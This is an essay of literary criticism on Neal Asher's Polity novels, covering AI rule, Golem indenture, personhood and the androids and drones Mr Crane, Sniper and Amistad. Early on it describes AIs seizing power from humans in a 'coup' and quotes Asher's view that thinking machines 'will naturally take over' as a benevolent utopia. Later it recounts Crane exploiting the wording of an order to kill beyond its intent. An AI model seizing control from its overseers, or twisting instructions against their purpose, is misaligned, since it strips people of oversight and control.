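# War drones, Golem androids and AI personhood in Neal Asher's Polity novels

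## The Polity and the legal standing of its artificial minds

Neal Asher, an English science fiction writer born in Essex in 1961, sets most of his novels in the Polity, a far-future interstellar society governed by artificial intelligences. Humans live there in comfort, potentially for ever, alongside androids, starships and fighting machines that have minds. Some of these machines own themselves, while others have an owner or a debt to work off. Asher never sets out the law behind this in one place, and the characters who explain it tend to be resentful, so readers have to piece it together from dialogue and flashbacks.

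The first of the novels, *Gridlinked*, came out in 2001. In *Interview for Angelica Jones* (2013), Asher described the years before that as 25 years of "running at the publishing wall with my head". His essay *Building the Polity* traces the setting to the 1980s, when he discovered the small presses, which were mostly booklets published from home for a couple of hundred readers. In the first Polity story, an agent stole a sample of hull metal from an alien ship. That story introduced the huge crab-like aliens that later became the prador, the Polity's great enemy, and a mysterious human who worked for the AIs running human civilisation. In another early story, a collector of antiquities hunts for Golem, androids with an artificial mind and a very strong metal skeleton, usually under synthetic flesh, which suggests that they were seen more as property than as citizens.

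Asher started to tie these pieces together in *Gridlinked*. He writes in *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books* that the setting grew "organically without much in the way of a plan", which matters when reading the novels for their law. He wanted a future in which he could tell any story, and he added rules as he needed them for the stories.

Publication dates are also a poor guide to when the novels are set. *The Skinner* appeared in 2002, a year after *Gridlinked*, but takes place some 625 years later. According to dates Asher worked out in a 2004 interview for Czech readers, its policeman, Sable Keech, dies about 75 years before *Gridlinked*, and the action takes place 700 years after his death. *Brass Man* (2005) has flashbacks, which Asher labels "retroacts", to a time before *Gridlinked*. One of these gives the fullest account of how an android becomes free, but the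 rule it describes may well have lapsed by the time of *The Skinner*, since the books don't establish that a single legal code lasted all six centuries.

### Who rules

In Asher's introduction, the AIs that come to govern the Polity first work for the governments and corporations of the early space age, which use them for their own gain. A scientist called Iverus Skaidon links his mind to one of these AIs, the Craystein Computer, and invents faster-than-light travel just before his mind "blows like a fuse". Groups of people scatter from the solar system, usually frozen in their ships. Shortly afterwards the AIs take over in a "relatively bloodless coup" that people call the Quiet War, and then guide a second wave of settlers outwards.

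Kara.Reviews, reviewing *The Line of Polity* (2003), describes AI rule as a benevolent dictatorship, with the AIs in charge "not because they conquered us but because they're just better at it". The books support the claim that the AIs are better at governing well enough, but the claim that they didn't conquer humanity is harder to reconcile with Asher's own word, "coup". The AIs still seized power, even if few people died and they governed well afterwards.

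Earth Central, an AI, heads the government. Under it are AIs that run whole sectors of space, then AIs that run single planets, then AIs that run transport, chiefly the runcibles, which are gateways for instant travel between worlds. Humans rank low in this order, though some hold responsible posts. Ian Cormac, the hero of *Gridlinked* and four later novels, is a human agent of Earth Central Security, the military and police service, but he takes his assignments from Earth Central. Citizenship in the Polity is therefore unlikely to give a human or an android a share in choosing the ruler.

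Asher presents AI rule favourably rather than as a warning. In a 2003 interview he said that people build tools to do things better than they can, such as pliers that grip harder than a hand, and that machines able to think better than humans "will naturally take over". AI managers, he said, could work around the clock and would never turn up with a hangover. He also couldn't think of a way for people to govern themselves "without stuffing it up". By 2017 he was calling the Polity books utopian and their AIs benevolent, because the AIs lack human politicians' drive for power and money, which he attributed to evolution. In the novels, human Separatists reject this view and use violence to try to free their worlds from AI rule.

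The ruling minds are only a few of the artificial minds in the books. A governing AI can create subminds, lesser minds that it directs. Other AIs are the minds of ships. Penny Royal, the rogue AI at the centre of the later *Transformation* trilogy, began inside a destroyer. Asher described its body in the 2013 interview as like a giant black sea urchin, so a ship mind evidently doesn't have to remain a ship. War drones are self-aware fighting machines, typically from the war against the prador. Golem look human, and Asher has said they owe much to the Terminator of the films.

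Other minds began, wholly or partly, as human. Orlandine, who spends several novels trying to master a dangerous alien technology, is in Asher's words "half AI, half human". An uploaded human is a person whose recorded mind runs in a machine or in another body. All these beings differ partly in where their minds came from, but at least as much in the work they do and the body or machine they occupy, both of which can change.

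### How a Golem earns its freedom

Asher's most detailed account of an artificial mind's legal position concerns the Golem. It comes in the second retroact of *Brass Man*, part of a series of flashbacks that also covers the theft of a prototype, Golem Twenty-five. The speaker is Pendle, an employee who resents having become redundant.

According to Pendle, Cybercorp, the company that makes Golem androids, loads each new mind into memory crystal, the physical store that holds it, before the mind has a body. The mind then chooses its body, which doesn't have to be an android's. Over 30 per cent choose something else and go into other kinds of work, so Cybercorp loses them as Golem.

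Those that do choose the Golem body work under indenture until they have repaid the cost of their construction plus a profit, after which they are free. Earth Central's economic authority, rather than Cybercorp, sets the profit. According to the first retroact, a free Golem upgrades itself instead of getting its upgrades from an owner.

Two real treaties offer definitions that can help distinguish citizenship with a start-up loan from bondage. The United Nations convention of 1956 on practices similar to slavery treats work for a debt as debt bondage if the work, fairly valued, doesn't go towards paying the debt off, or if the length and nature of the service have no defined limit. Pendle's Golem mostly avoids the first condition, because its work counts against what it owes and the debt has a ceiling that the company can't raise at will. It comes closer to meeting the second. The limit,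 at least as Pendle tells it, is a sum of money and not a number of years, so a Golem in badly paid work might serve for a very long time.

The League of Nations convention of 1926 is much stricter. It defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom somebody exercises any of the powers of ownership, and it makes no exception for temporary ownership. If the "owned" Golem of the first retroact are those still under indenture, as seems natural to assume, they clearly meet this definition. The detail about upgrades matters more here than the money, because an employer who holds a worker's debt controls the worker's time, whereas an owner who decides on a Golem's upgrades helps determine what the Golem is, and the effects will last after it is freed.

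Minds can choose whether to become Golem, which helps justify the debt, though perhaps only partly. The choice looks real, since Cybercorp loses three minds in ten to other work. But a mind that chooses to be a Golem agrees only to the part of the debt that covers its metal skeleton and synthetic skin. It could not have agreed to any part that covers making the mind itself. Indentured servants who sailed to Britain's American colonies sold some years of labour for a passage that many of them had wanted, whereas a Golem is partly in the position of a child whose parents charge it for being born. It would help to know whether the minds that choose other work owe anything for their own making. If they don't, Cybercorp has to recover that money somewhere, probably from the minds that agreed to be Golem.

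The Polity's indenture differs from the familiar arrangement of human masters and a servant caste, because an AI government sets the terms on which new AIs serve. A Golem's low position can't come from being artificial, since Earth Central is artificial too and outranks everybody. Minds are bound or free depending on whether they have paid off their indenture. The system could still be exploitative, because old minds could live off young ones as easily as humans could. The rule on profit can be read as protecting the Golem, by capping what a company can earn from it, or as the state's permission to take more from a Golem than it cost.

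Asher's own description of the Polity makes it harder to justify billing a new person for its materials plus a margin. Asher said in 2017 that "there is no lack of resources" there, and the rulers have no appetite for money. The charge may exist because Cybercorp is a business and someone has to pay it, or the retroact may show an early practice that later died out. Asher may also have simply liked some grubby commerce in his utopia and, because the setting grew without a plan, never reconciled the two.

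Pendle's account is decent evidence that the indenture exists and roughly how it works, but poor evidence of whether it is fair. The basic facts are the kind an employee would know, and the plot gives them some support, since the first retroact also divides Golem into owned and free. But a resentful employee might exaggerate the company's greed, or how well the machines do out of the arrangement while humans lose their jobs.

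The other novels add less than one might expect. The closest they come to a general statement of an AI's rights is from another hostile witness, Dr Sylac, in the opening chapter of *Dark Intelligence* (2015), reprinted on the novel's Worlds Without End page. Sylac is a surgeon serving a prison sentence as a recorded mind in storage for illegal experiments in human augmentation. He says the AIs would have people believe that anyone who kills "a sentient being" automatically suffers true death, the complete erasure of the mind. If Sylac reports the rule correctly, it is not limited to human victims, and killing a Golem ought to count as murder whether or not the Golem has finished paying for itself.

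Sylac also says that the rule is partly a sham. He knows of many murderers in storage whom nobody has erased, and says it's much easier to sentence people to true death "when they're not useful". He has good reason to be bitter, but he is in storage himself, so he is in a position to know, and his own case supports his claim. Thorvald Spear, the narrator and Sylac's former colleague, thinks that some of Sylac's actions deserved permanent death, and is surprised that the AIs kept his mind. Sylac supposes that they weighed the lives his research saved against the lives it took. So the law protects sentient beings in general, but the AIs who apply it make exceptions for offenders they consider valuable.

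The texts contain almost nothing more on legal standing. Pendle discusses price and choice, and Sylac discusses killing, but neither explains whether a Golem can vote on anything, where it could dispute its bill, or what happens if it stops working before paying it off. The position of subminds is even less clear. A governing AI makes and directs them, and there is no sign that they could pay to be free of it. In his introduction, Asher calls the drones and warships that turn against humanity "disenfranchised", probably meaning only that they no longer have a place. Taken literally, the word would mean that a machine can hold a franchise and lose it.

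### A person in another body

The novels are fairly consistent that a person goes where their mind goes. Gant, a soldier in the Cormac books, is still Gant after his mind has gone into a Golem body, though he is then physically the same sort of object as the androids that Cybercorp makes. If the law went by bodies, he would have the same standing as an indentured Golem. As Pendle describes the indenture, however, it applies to minds that the company has newly made, which owe a debt for their creation, so it doesn't cover Gant, whose mind is older than his Golem body.

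*Dark Intelligence* applies the same idea to a body of flesh. Spear dies in the war against the prador, but Sylac had earlier put a recording device in his skull, a ruby about as long as two joints of a little finger with a computing lattice running through the crystal. More than a century later, somebody who knows Sylac's work recognises the ruby, set in a brooch in a jeweller's window. An AI that examines it makes only basic repairs, for fear of losing the data. "That data being you," Sylac tells Spear, who accepts that the "me" doing the thinking is a recording of the original. The Polity's AIs don't seem to worry about the philosophical objection that a recording of a man is not the man. They have grown a new body from Spear's DNA, and they hold that he is "owed a life" for his war service, a debt they can owe the recording only if it is the person who served.

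This also reverses the Golem's arrangement, in which the body comes first and the work afterwards. Spear received his body in return for work he had already done. Sylac is working for his as well, since the AIs have promised him a shorter sentence and a better place in the queue at Soulbank, the store where recorded minds wait for new bodies. In each case the authorities set the terms and require service in exchange for a body, so the Golem seems a little less like a special case. In the Polity a mind may be a person without having any automatic claim to a body, and this applies to some humans too.

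The Polity's punishment of murderers is evidence that it identifies a person with their mind. It wipes the minds of certain convicted killers and gives their bodies to other minds. If a person were a living human body, the murderer would survive with different memories, and the state would have punished nobody. The punishment makes sense only if wiping the mind executes the killer. The mind that receives the body has committed no crime and carries no sentence. Sylac's phrase for true death, the "utter erasure of you from existence", rests on the same assumption.

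Outside the fiction, Asher has gone further and doubted whether the distinction between humans and machines will last long enough to need a law. His undated essay *Into The Machine* uses the same example as the 2003 interview, a pair of pliers, but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that tools are extensions of people, and that people keep making the connection more direct, from soft grips on the pliers to artificial limbs wired into the nerves. He predicts that replacement parts will eventually be better than the originals, and that people will want them whether they need them or not. By the time anyone could build a machine capable of destroying humanity, he expects humans to have upgraded themselves to match. They will load their minds into machines and machine minds into their own, until the two are as hard to separate as the egg white and sugar in a meringue.

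Asher writes that all this "refutes many of the plot elements of *Gridlinked*", with its all-powerful AIs, psychotic android and tireless Golem. It also contradicts what he told an interviewer in 2003, that machines will naturally take over because they think better than people do. In the essay, he says it will be "too late for the machines to take over" because people will have become at least their equals. The novels use both ideas, the first in Earth Central and its subordinates and the second in Gant and Orlandine. An indenture that binds only newly made minds depends on being able to tell which minds are new, and that would get steadily harder in a society where people had become the machines' equals.

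## Mr Crane and the moral freedom of Golem, 2001 to 2005

Mr Crane is probably the best-loved android in the Polity books, although he begins as a weapon. In *Gridlinked*, the Separatist Arian Pelter takes him out of storage to hunt Ian Cormac from planet to planet for killing Pelter's sister. Crane is brass, silent and two and a half metres tall, and he can pull people apart with his hands. Green Man Review's *Neal Asher's Brass Man* notes his lace-up boots, his coat and a hat tilted at "a rakish angle". When Earth Central Security's agents catch up with Pelter, their Golem Twenty is no match for Crane, a Golem Twenty-five. Cento and Aiden, two Golem Thirties on Cormac's side, finally bring Crane down during a battle in a forest, where Cormac kills Pelter.

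Asher created Crane late, while lengthening *Gridlinked*. He told Fantasy Book Critic (2007) that the first version ran to only 65,000 words and Macmillan wanted more. Simon Kavanagh, who wrote a reader's report on it, suggested expanding Pelter's side of the plot, and Asher added Crane as part of that expansion. According to Phil, a reviewer on Goodreads, Asher explains in the foreword to *Brass Man* that he brought Crane back because readers were fond of him. Asher seems to have used Crane to explore whether machines can be moral only later, when he had to explain what had gone wrong with him.

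### Androids without the Three Laws

Asher was more than halfway through *Brass Man* when he gave the 2003 interview, titled *A Couple of Pints at the Quart Pot* on his site. The interviewer pointed out that Crane is insane and asked whether Golem would be moral people unless something like that happened to them. Asher joked that he had seen the Three Laws of Robotics coming, then answered, "No, basically." He made fun of the "Trekkie assumption" that an android with a positronic brain is always a good guy who won't kill anybody. He liked a scene in which a person tells a Golem "you can't kill me" and the Golem asks why, followed by the word "Thump".

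The laws come from Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Asimov's robots have these rules in their positronic brains. *Star Trek* later borrowed the positronic brain for its android, Data, which explains the mention of Trekkies.

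Later in the interview Asher wondered aloud whether Golem that "go around ripping people's heads off" might be an answer to Asimov's laws. The remark sounds at least half like a joke, so it shouldn't be read as a worked-out theory. It is also a little unfair to Asimov, since many of his stories are about the laws producing results that nobody wanted. Asher is really criticizing the comfortable assumption that androids are good by design.

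Dropping that assumption means that Golem can deserve praise or blame, though he doesn't spell this out. A Golem that couldn't hurt anyone would be safe, but it would make little sense to praise its restraint. If a sane, undamaged Golem can choose to kill for a bad reason, it can take credit for refusing and be blamed for killing. Dr Sylac's rule in *Dark Intelligence*, that anyone who kills a sentient being suffers true death, would be pointless as a threat to Golem if they were unable to kill.

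The inference isn't conclusive. Nobody thinks less of a kind woman because cruelty has become unthinkable to her, so moral credit can't depend only on the ability to do wrong. The source of the restraint seems to matter too. The woman's grew out of her own judgement, whereas the First Law is in the robot before it has any. Cybercorp makes the minds of Golem too, and presumably gives them some starting character, but genes and parents do that for people. Asher's view requires only that the company leave a Golem enough room to turn out well or badly.

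Crane is an awkward example of this freedom because he has so little of it, and the interviewer had already set him aside as a special case. In *Gridlinked*, he follows Pelter's orders with no First Law to restrain him, like one of Asimov's robots with the Second Law intact and the First removed, so his obedience makes him dangerous. Cento and Aiden show the difference from Asimov better, even though they are on the heroes' side. They are soldiers, and Asimov's First Law would make a robot useless as a soldier against human enemies. The Polity depends on androids that can kill and that have good reasons when they do.

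### How Crane became a killer

The retroacts in *Brass Man* go back to the launch of Cybercorp's prototype Golem Twenty-five. Pendle, whose complaints about the company are the main source on indenture, tampers with the prototype's memory crystal, and thieves then take it. The tampering makes Pendle a more compromised witness than resentment alone would suggest.

How the new owners treated Crane matters more. Green Man Review describes the retroacts as showing his creation, his subjugation and the perversion of his mind by his former masters. According to TV Tropes' fan-written page *The Polity*, he ended up with a serial killer's memories. That is a weak source for such an important fact, but the claim fits the rest of the story. Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Brass Man* says that Crane has a violent past "he can't fully forget or truly remember", which would be an odd description of a healthy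 artificial mind with only its own memories.

The implanted memories challenge the idea that a person goes where their mind goes, because Crane's crystal already had somebody in it. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke made memory the test of whether someone is the same person who did a thing. By that test, Crane could be guilty of murders that a human committed before anybody loaded the memories into him, and perhaps before Cybercorp built him, which can't be right. The Polity would need to ask how a memory got into a mind as well as whether it is there. The soldier Gant's memories are still his own in a Golem body because he lived through the events, while Crane's captors forced the killer's memories on him.

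It also follows that Crane was a victim before he was a killer. The Polity treats the destruction of a mind as death, so whoever broke the original Golem Twenty-five came close to murdering him. Only his later recovery shows that his mind was not completely destroyed.

In the 2003 interview Asher was wary of explaining villains in this way. He asked how far he should go into whether Pelter's father had abused him, and said he was writing action stories and didn't want to get too involved in the psychology. He left Pelter more or less unexplained, but gave Crane, a machine, a damaged childhood.

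### Skellor

Cento and Aiden's victory doesn't last. Skellor, the villain of *The Line of Polity*, is a human scientist who has merged with an artificial intelligence and with Jain technology, relics of an extinct alien species that give their users great power and take control of them. Everyone believes him dead until a salvage ship finds the bridge pod of the starship he had taken over. Mark Chitty recounts in SFFWorld's *Brass Man by Neal Asher* that Skellor then tracks down Crane's remains and uses Jain technology to revive him, stronger than before. Skellor wants help finding Dragon, an enormous alien now living on Cull, a poor desert world outside the Polity.

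The repair is imperfect, and so is Skellor's control. Green Man Review calls it "haphazard" and Crane an "often unpredictable brass slave", and Kirkus Reviews likewise calls him "enslaved to Skellor". Crane meanwhile tries constantly to reconcile the fragments of his mind "in order to become whole and sane", as Roddy Williams puts it on Goodreads. The publisher's blurb is less hopeful, saying that he might find sanity in the next instant or not for a thousand years, which makes his effort sound more like a blind search through combinations than therapy.

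Crane collects trophies, according to Williams, and Worlds in Ink's *Brass Man* (2011) describes him playing with his "toys" in a way that seems almost childlike. The play may be part of his repair, since a mind in pieces might work on its problem by sorting objects. The habit could equally be left over from the killer whose memories he carries, because human serial killers collect trophies too. Possibly both are true, and Crane is using a habit he got from the killer to free himself from that influence.

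### Which killings are his

Blame is easiest to assign for the killings that Crane carries out under direct orders. English law has long held that someone who gets an "innocent agent", such as a small child or an insane person, to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Pelter and Skellor both fit the description of someone who uses such an agent. The people who gave Crane a murderer's memories should have expected the murders, so they share the blame. Pendle's part is harder to judge. Tampering with the crystal wronged the Golem and helped to start everything that followed, but Pendle would be answerable for the later deaths only if they were foreseeable. The original serial killer probably bears no blame for them, unless he had some say in what became of his memories.

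Whether Crane himself is innocent depends on what is wrong with him. He may be unable to refuse an order, so that his body kills while he looks on, or he may be able to refuse but too deranged to see why he should. English judges set out a test for the second condition in 1843, after the trial of Daniel M'Naghten. Under that test, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Green Man Review describes Crane's actions as "largely involuntary", which points to the first condition, though "largely" leaves room for some actions that are his own.

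One episode seems to be of this kind. According to TV Tropes, Crane has orders to go to a compound on an island and kill the leader of a terrorist group, and to kill others only if they get in his way. This restriction is meant to limit the deaths. Crane then sees that the group feeds its captives to the local sea creatures. Instead of walking straight to the compound, he walks around the island in a spiral, so that everyone eventually gets in his way.

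To do this, Crane has to understand what the order is for, notice that its wording allows something else, and find a way to obey the wording while defeating the purpose. A machine that only carried out commands would have taken the direct route. Whoever gave the order is therefore responsible for the leader's death, but Crane himself seems responsible for the extra deaths. Those killings are also the first thing in his story that resembles a moral judgement, since he is provoked by the treatment of the captives. If he can be outraged on behalf of strangers, he probably knows that killing people can be wrong, and then the same evidence that he has a conscience means the M'Naghten test no longer excuses him.

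A less flattering explanation is that a mind full of a serial killer's memories might want to kill everyone on the island anyway and use any excuse the order left open. TV Tropes says that Crane "chose" to reinterpret his instructions, but that is a fan's word, and his behaviour would look much the same either way. The same page says that he goes berserk if anybody damages his coat, trousers, boots or hat. Killings over clothing would be his own in the sense that no master wanted them, but they suggest compulsion more than judgement, which makes it a little harder to read what he did on the island as an act of justice.

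Skellor, like Crane, is partly under the control of something else. Danielle L. Parker writes in *Neal Asher, Brass Man* (2007) that the Jain infestation has subverted his purpose, and Kirkus Reviews says that he is looking for Dragon for help controlling what is growing inside his body. If Crane can plead that another will has taken him over, so can Skellor. But Skellor's plea ought to fail, because he discovered the technology and used it, much as a drunk driver chooses to drink. Crane didn't choose what happened to his crystal or ask anyone to revive him.

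Once Crane regains control, he can refuse orders, so he is responsible for what he does from then on. That doesn't make him guilty of what Pelter and Skellor had him do earlier. Still, it would be strange if a sane Crane felt about those deaths as a bystander would. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too quickly. A sane Crane would be in the same position as the driver, but for many deaths.

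If Asher meant what he said in the interview, an undamaged Golem isn't bound to be moral, so restoring Crane's sanity gives him back a choice without settling how he will use it. Chitty says only that he goes from single-minded killing machine to "something…. more". Jim Mcclanahan, on Goodreads, says the novel left him to speculate about what Crane would do next. According to TV Tropes, one of Dragon's spheres later alters Crane so that he can control Jain technology without being infected by it, which shows that Dragon was prepared to trust him with great power despite his history.

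### What the critics made of it

Reviewers disagreed about the moral depth of *Brass Man*. Parker thought that nobody could read it without asking what, if anything, intelligence has to do with morality, and that Crane embodies the question. Publishers Weekly's review found that the plot and the action "make up for a lack of character development and moral complexity". It lists Crane among three monstrous creatures that threaten the Polity and calls him the killing machine who does Skellor's bidding. That describes Crane's actions accurately enough, but it leaves out the retroacts, which contain most of the book's moral complexity.

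Publishers Weekly's complaint about thin characters is more justified for the rest of the cast. Parker, who began the series with this book, saw Skellor as "simply a crazed ghoul run amok". Fantasy Book Critic's review of *Brass Man* (2007) also complained of thin characters, and called Crane probably the most developed of them because of the retroacts. In Asher's defence, it suggested that androids and AIs may lack the capacity for growth, but Crane is an android and grows more than any other character. When Fantasy Book Critic put the general complaint to Asher, he replied that he could refute any review by quoting another, and that he wanted readers to finish his books feeling as if they had just watched *Terminator*.

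Parker's question is a good one, but Crane may not be the best evidence for an answer. His story separates morality from obedience and sanity more than from intelligence. The AIs in the same novel that plot to get hold of Jain technology, even if it means the end of the human race, are far cleverer than Crane. Parker also discusses them, through the warship Jack Ketch's battle with its former allies. They come closer to what Asher had in mind in the interview, because their minds are undamaged and they still do wrong.

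About four in five of the roughly 7,700 people who rated the book on Goodreads gave it four or five stars. The objections to Crane's part in it concern how Asher tells the story. Lady*M found his memories "heavy handed", and Stevie Kincade lost track among dozens of flashbacks and some twenty points of view. Scott, who liked the treatment of Crane, thought he had minimal influence on the novel's events, and Phil said much the same. If they are right, Crane's recovery is separate from the fight against Skellor, and a reader who skims the retroacts can follow the main plot but miss why Crane is more than a monster.

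Many reviewers ended up on Crane's side. Michael Mayer III was surprised to find himself rooting for him, and Worlds in Ink wanted to cuddle him while admitting that he'd probably rip both your arms off. Michael Battaglia, who disliked the novel, didn't find Crane frightening, but thought he might have if Crane had killed a character he cared about. His complaint also bears on the moral question, because a reader who learns a great deal about the killer and hardly anything about his victims will find him easy to forgive. Reviewers' affection for Crane is therefore weak evidence that he deserves it.

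## The war drones Sniper and Amistad, from 2002

Readers are about as fond of Asher's war drones as they are of Mr Crane, although the drones look much less like people than Crane, who has boots and a hat. Amistad resembles an iron scorpion big enough to be mistaken for a car at first glance. In a passage that Douglas R. Cobb quotes in Curled Up's *Shadow of the Scorpion*, it has a particle cannon and two missile launchers where its mouth should be.

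Most of the drones' charm is in how they talk. *Russell Letson Reviews The Soldier by Neal Asher* (2018) lists "snarky battle drones" among the familiar types in Asher's fiction. Unlike Crane, Sniper and Amistad seem like free agents from the start. It's less clear whether the Polity regards them as citizens or as old military equipment with personalities.

### Soldiers without a war

War drones typically date from the war against the prador, whose soldiers have very little independence. According to Curled Up, adult prador enslave their young, who will fight to the death to obey an adult's orders even after the adult has died. The Kirkus review of *The Skinner* explains that the prador also removed the brains of captured humans and used the bodies as mindless slaves. Asher gave the Polity fighting machines that bicker and swear, a pointed contrast with the prador's obedient forces, whether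 or not he planned it.

Building such machines would also make practical sense. A drone fighting out of reach of its commanders has to choose its own targets and decide when a plan has failed, and a mind capable of that will probably have opinions about other things. Or Asher may just have wanted comic relief. Hobbit, in *The Voyage of the Sable Keech by Neal Asher*, counts humour among Asher's strengths and thinks it rather unusual in a science fiction writer.

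After the war, a war drone is still heavily armed but has no particular enemy to fight. Sniper finds work on a dangerous planet where some enemies from the war reappear, and Amistad becomes an investigator. Tigger, a surveillance drone in *Hilldiggers* (2007), is a useful comparison. It secretly watches Sudoria and Brumal, two worlds that fought each other for nearly a century, while the Polity's human envoy, David McCrooger, makes contact openly. Tigger could ruin his mission by revealing itself at the wrong moment, so the Polity must trust its judgement as well as its sensors. That trust alone doesn't make a drone a citizen, since people also trust guard dogs.

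### Sniper and the Warden

*The Skinner* takes place on Spatterjay, an ocean world at the edge of the Polity where leeches spread a virus that makes almost everything, including infected humans, very hard to kill. An AI called the Warden governs the planet, or at least watches all of it and interferes "as it sees fit", in Kirkus Reviews' phrase. Free-roaming subminds help it. The review lists Sniper separately, as "an antique, autonomous war drone".

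On Goodreads' page for *The Skinner*, Phil describes Sniper as an ornery old drone who works for the AI in charge, while Dirk Grobbelaar calls him a "spunky submind/drone". Phil's description is compatible with Sniper's autonomy, since working for the AI doesn't mean belonging to it. Grobbelaar's blurs the difference between a submind and an independent drone. This matters because the Warden makes a submind and gives it its purpose, so if the two disagree, it's hard to say why the submind's view should count separately. Sniper has a past of his own. The war ended some 700 years before the novel, so if he fought in it he is at least that old, which ought to be long enough to work off any debt of the kind a new Golem owes.

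Another Goodreads reader, Stephen, says Sniper has "an attitude and 'authority' issues". Christian Sauve's *The Skinner, Neal Asher* describes the most amusing character as a war drone "with a tenacity of its own". These are good signs of independence, because a machine that could only obey would have no trouble with authority. But they don't show that Sniper may refuse an order, since soldiers can complain about orders and still carry them out.

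Sniper's appetite for fighting is weaker evidence of his freedom than it seems. A manufacturer that wants willing soldiers can build minds that enjoy combat, and then it hardly needs to give them orders. Sniper may be doing both what he likes and what his makers intended. Doing something that no weapons designer would have wanted from him would be stronger evidence that he is free.

### Ten years as a planet's governor

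Sniper, a war drone, spends years governing the planet Spatterjay between the first two Spatterjay novels. According to the blurb on Goodreads' page for *The Voyage of the Sable Keech*, he has been Warden for ten years when he finally takes delivery of a new drone shell, which has powerful engines, more lethal weapons and thicker armour than his old one. Hobbit puts only five years between the two books.

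Sniper's mind survives the loss of his old body, as the soldier Gant's does, but Sniper changes more drastically, from a single fighting machine to running a world and back again. The novel treats him as Sniper throughout. The word "shell" suggests that the armour and guns are only things he uses.

It is harder to say who the Warden is. In *The Skinner* the Warden and Sniper are two minds, and then Sniper is the Warden. Later in *The Voyage of the Sable Keech* they are apparently two again, since Andreas, on Goodreads, describes a stranded prador trying to repair his ship while both watch him. "Warden" may just be a job, like "mayor", that Sniper held for a while and gave up. But a mind that runs a planet might have to merge with whatever ran it before, in which case the Warden of those ten years was partly Sniper and partly somebody else, and the two later separated.

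The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that when minds divide or merge, there may be no fact about which of the resulting people is the original. He thought that what matters is how much of the person's memory, character and intentions carries on. Sniper does very well by that standard. He is still interested in weapons after a decade in charge of a planet, and gets himself bigger guns.

Since Sniper's mind can move, it could presumably also be copied, and then in a defeat he would lose only some memories and an expensive shell. SelfAwarePatterns' *The Technician* (2025) complains that Asher's characters who could make backups often haven't, apparently so that the stories keep a feeling of jeopardy. Backups also affect how brave the drones are, because a Sniper with a recent backup risks much less in a fight than the humans beside him do.

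In *Orbus* (2009) Sniper has left Spatterjay for the Graveyard, a region with few laws. Dan Hartland, who hated the novel, quotes in his Strange Horizons review a conversation between a drone called Thirteen and Gurnard, a ship's mind. Gurnard explains how removing three powerful prador would make their kingdom collapse. Thirteen supposes that Earth Central Security would let the prador destroy each other and then deal with the aftermath. Gurnard thinks this is neat. Thirteen finds it "not very moral", and Gurnard asks who ever accused AIs of morality.

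Hartland took this exchange as a failed attempt at cold machine logic, and found Asher's AIs "confused and impassive". The exchange can be read at least as well as a disagreement. The drone Thirteen objects to the plan on grounds other than whether it would work, and does so on behalf of an enemy species. Gurnard's joke fits Asher's 2003 remark that nothing about being an android makes a mind good, but the joke only works if Gurnard understands Thirteen's objection.

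### Amistad and the missing memory

*Shadow of the Scorpion* covers Ian Cormac's boyhood, from about eight to eleven, and his first years as a soldier. During his boyhood, his father and his elder brother, Dax, are away fighting the prador. Ian sees the scorpion drone, Amistad, after a ball game, and later sees it again, or thinks he does, through an underwater window in a hotel room. According to io9's *"Shadow of the Scorpion" Is a War Novel with Sting*, the drone seems to be following him, even on holiday. The grown Cormac feels that it is important but doesn't know why, because his mother, Hannah, had some of his memories erased. Neal Asher's site describes him as carrying "losses he doesn't remember". Amistad keeps reappearing and, according to Publishers Weekly's *Shadow of the Scorpion*, finally reveals what happened to Cormac's father in an earlier battle.

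Hannah thought the memories too disturbing for a child. Parents routinely make medical decisions for eight-year-olds, and sparing a boy from horror is a decent reason. But a parent decides for a child because he can't yet decide for himself, and the erasure lasts after he can. So Hannah also decided for the adult, who clearly disagrees, since he spends much of the book trying to get the memories back. A parent could partly answer this objection by telling the grown child what was erased.

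Dax's case is different because he is an adult who chooses to have his own war memories edited out after coming home traumatised. He may still be making a mistake, and he may regret it. io9's reviewer asks whether people should lose such memories for the sake of their health or keep them at the risk of their sanity, and thinks the novel gives several answers.

Amistad gives Cormac a fact rather than a memory. Hannah may have had some authority over what her young son had to relive, but she can't have had the same authority over the facts of a battle, and Amistad doesn't need any right to Cormac's memories to tell him something it knows. The drone's method is easier to object to. If Amistad wanted to respect Hannah's decision, it should have kept out of the boy's sight. If it thought she was wrong, it shouldn't have left him for years with a frightening memory of a giant scorpion that he couldn't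 explain.

Duty would explain the message but not the lurking so well, because an army can inform a family by letter. Guilt is possible. Publishers Weekly reads the book as an indictment of war, in which winning may turn the good guys into something worse than their enemies, and a war drone could have plenty to regret. But Amistad would need to have played some part in the father's fate, or at least believe it had. Friendship with the father, or a promise to him, seems too convenient for a war story, but it best fits a drone that keeps coming back for the son and waits until he is a man. Any of these motives would make Amistad more than equipment. Alternatively, Earth Central Security may have sent the drone to watch the family, in which case its patience was part of the job.

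### Amistad on Masada

Amistad has a different job by the time of *The Technician* (2010), which is set on Masada about twenty years after the planet's brutal theocracy fell and the Polity took over. Jeremiah Tombs, once a member of the religious police, survived an attack by the Technician, a huge predator that makes sculptures from its victims' bones. The attack left him insane and without a face, and the Technician may have put something into his mind. Vector's *The Technician* describes a race to uncover knowledge he doesn't realise he has, before something ancient and hostile reaches the planet.

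According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis, Amistad must find this out, and the answer may explain why an alien species, the Atheter, destroyed itself. Amistad recruits Chanter, who studies the Technician's art, and Lief Grant, a former rebel commander, according to Neal Asher's site. A machine built as a weapon is now choosing human staff and running an inquiry that a planet's safety may depend on.

That is real authority, but someone can have authority without being free. Ottoman sultans appointed men who were legally their slaves as grand viziers, and these men commanded armies of free people. Amistad's interest in insane minds, which SelfAwarePatterns mentions, is better evidence of independence, because a weapons designer has hardly any reason to make a drone curious about madness. Sniper's designer may have made it like combat, which would be useful in a war drone.

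This curiosity led Amistad to find Penny Royal, a sadistic AI that everyone thought was dead, after an alien mechanism had attacked it. Amistad repaired it, cut out an "eighth state" of its mind that was making it insane, and kept it as an assistant. Hannah similarly decided which part of her son's mind to remove. Amistad had more justification, because Penny Royal was a danger to others, while Ian only risked being unhappy.

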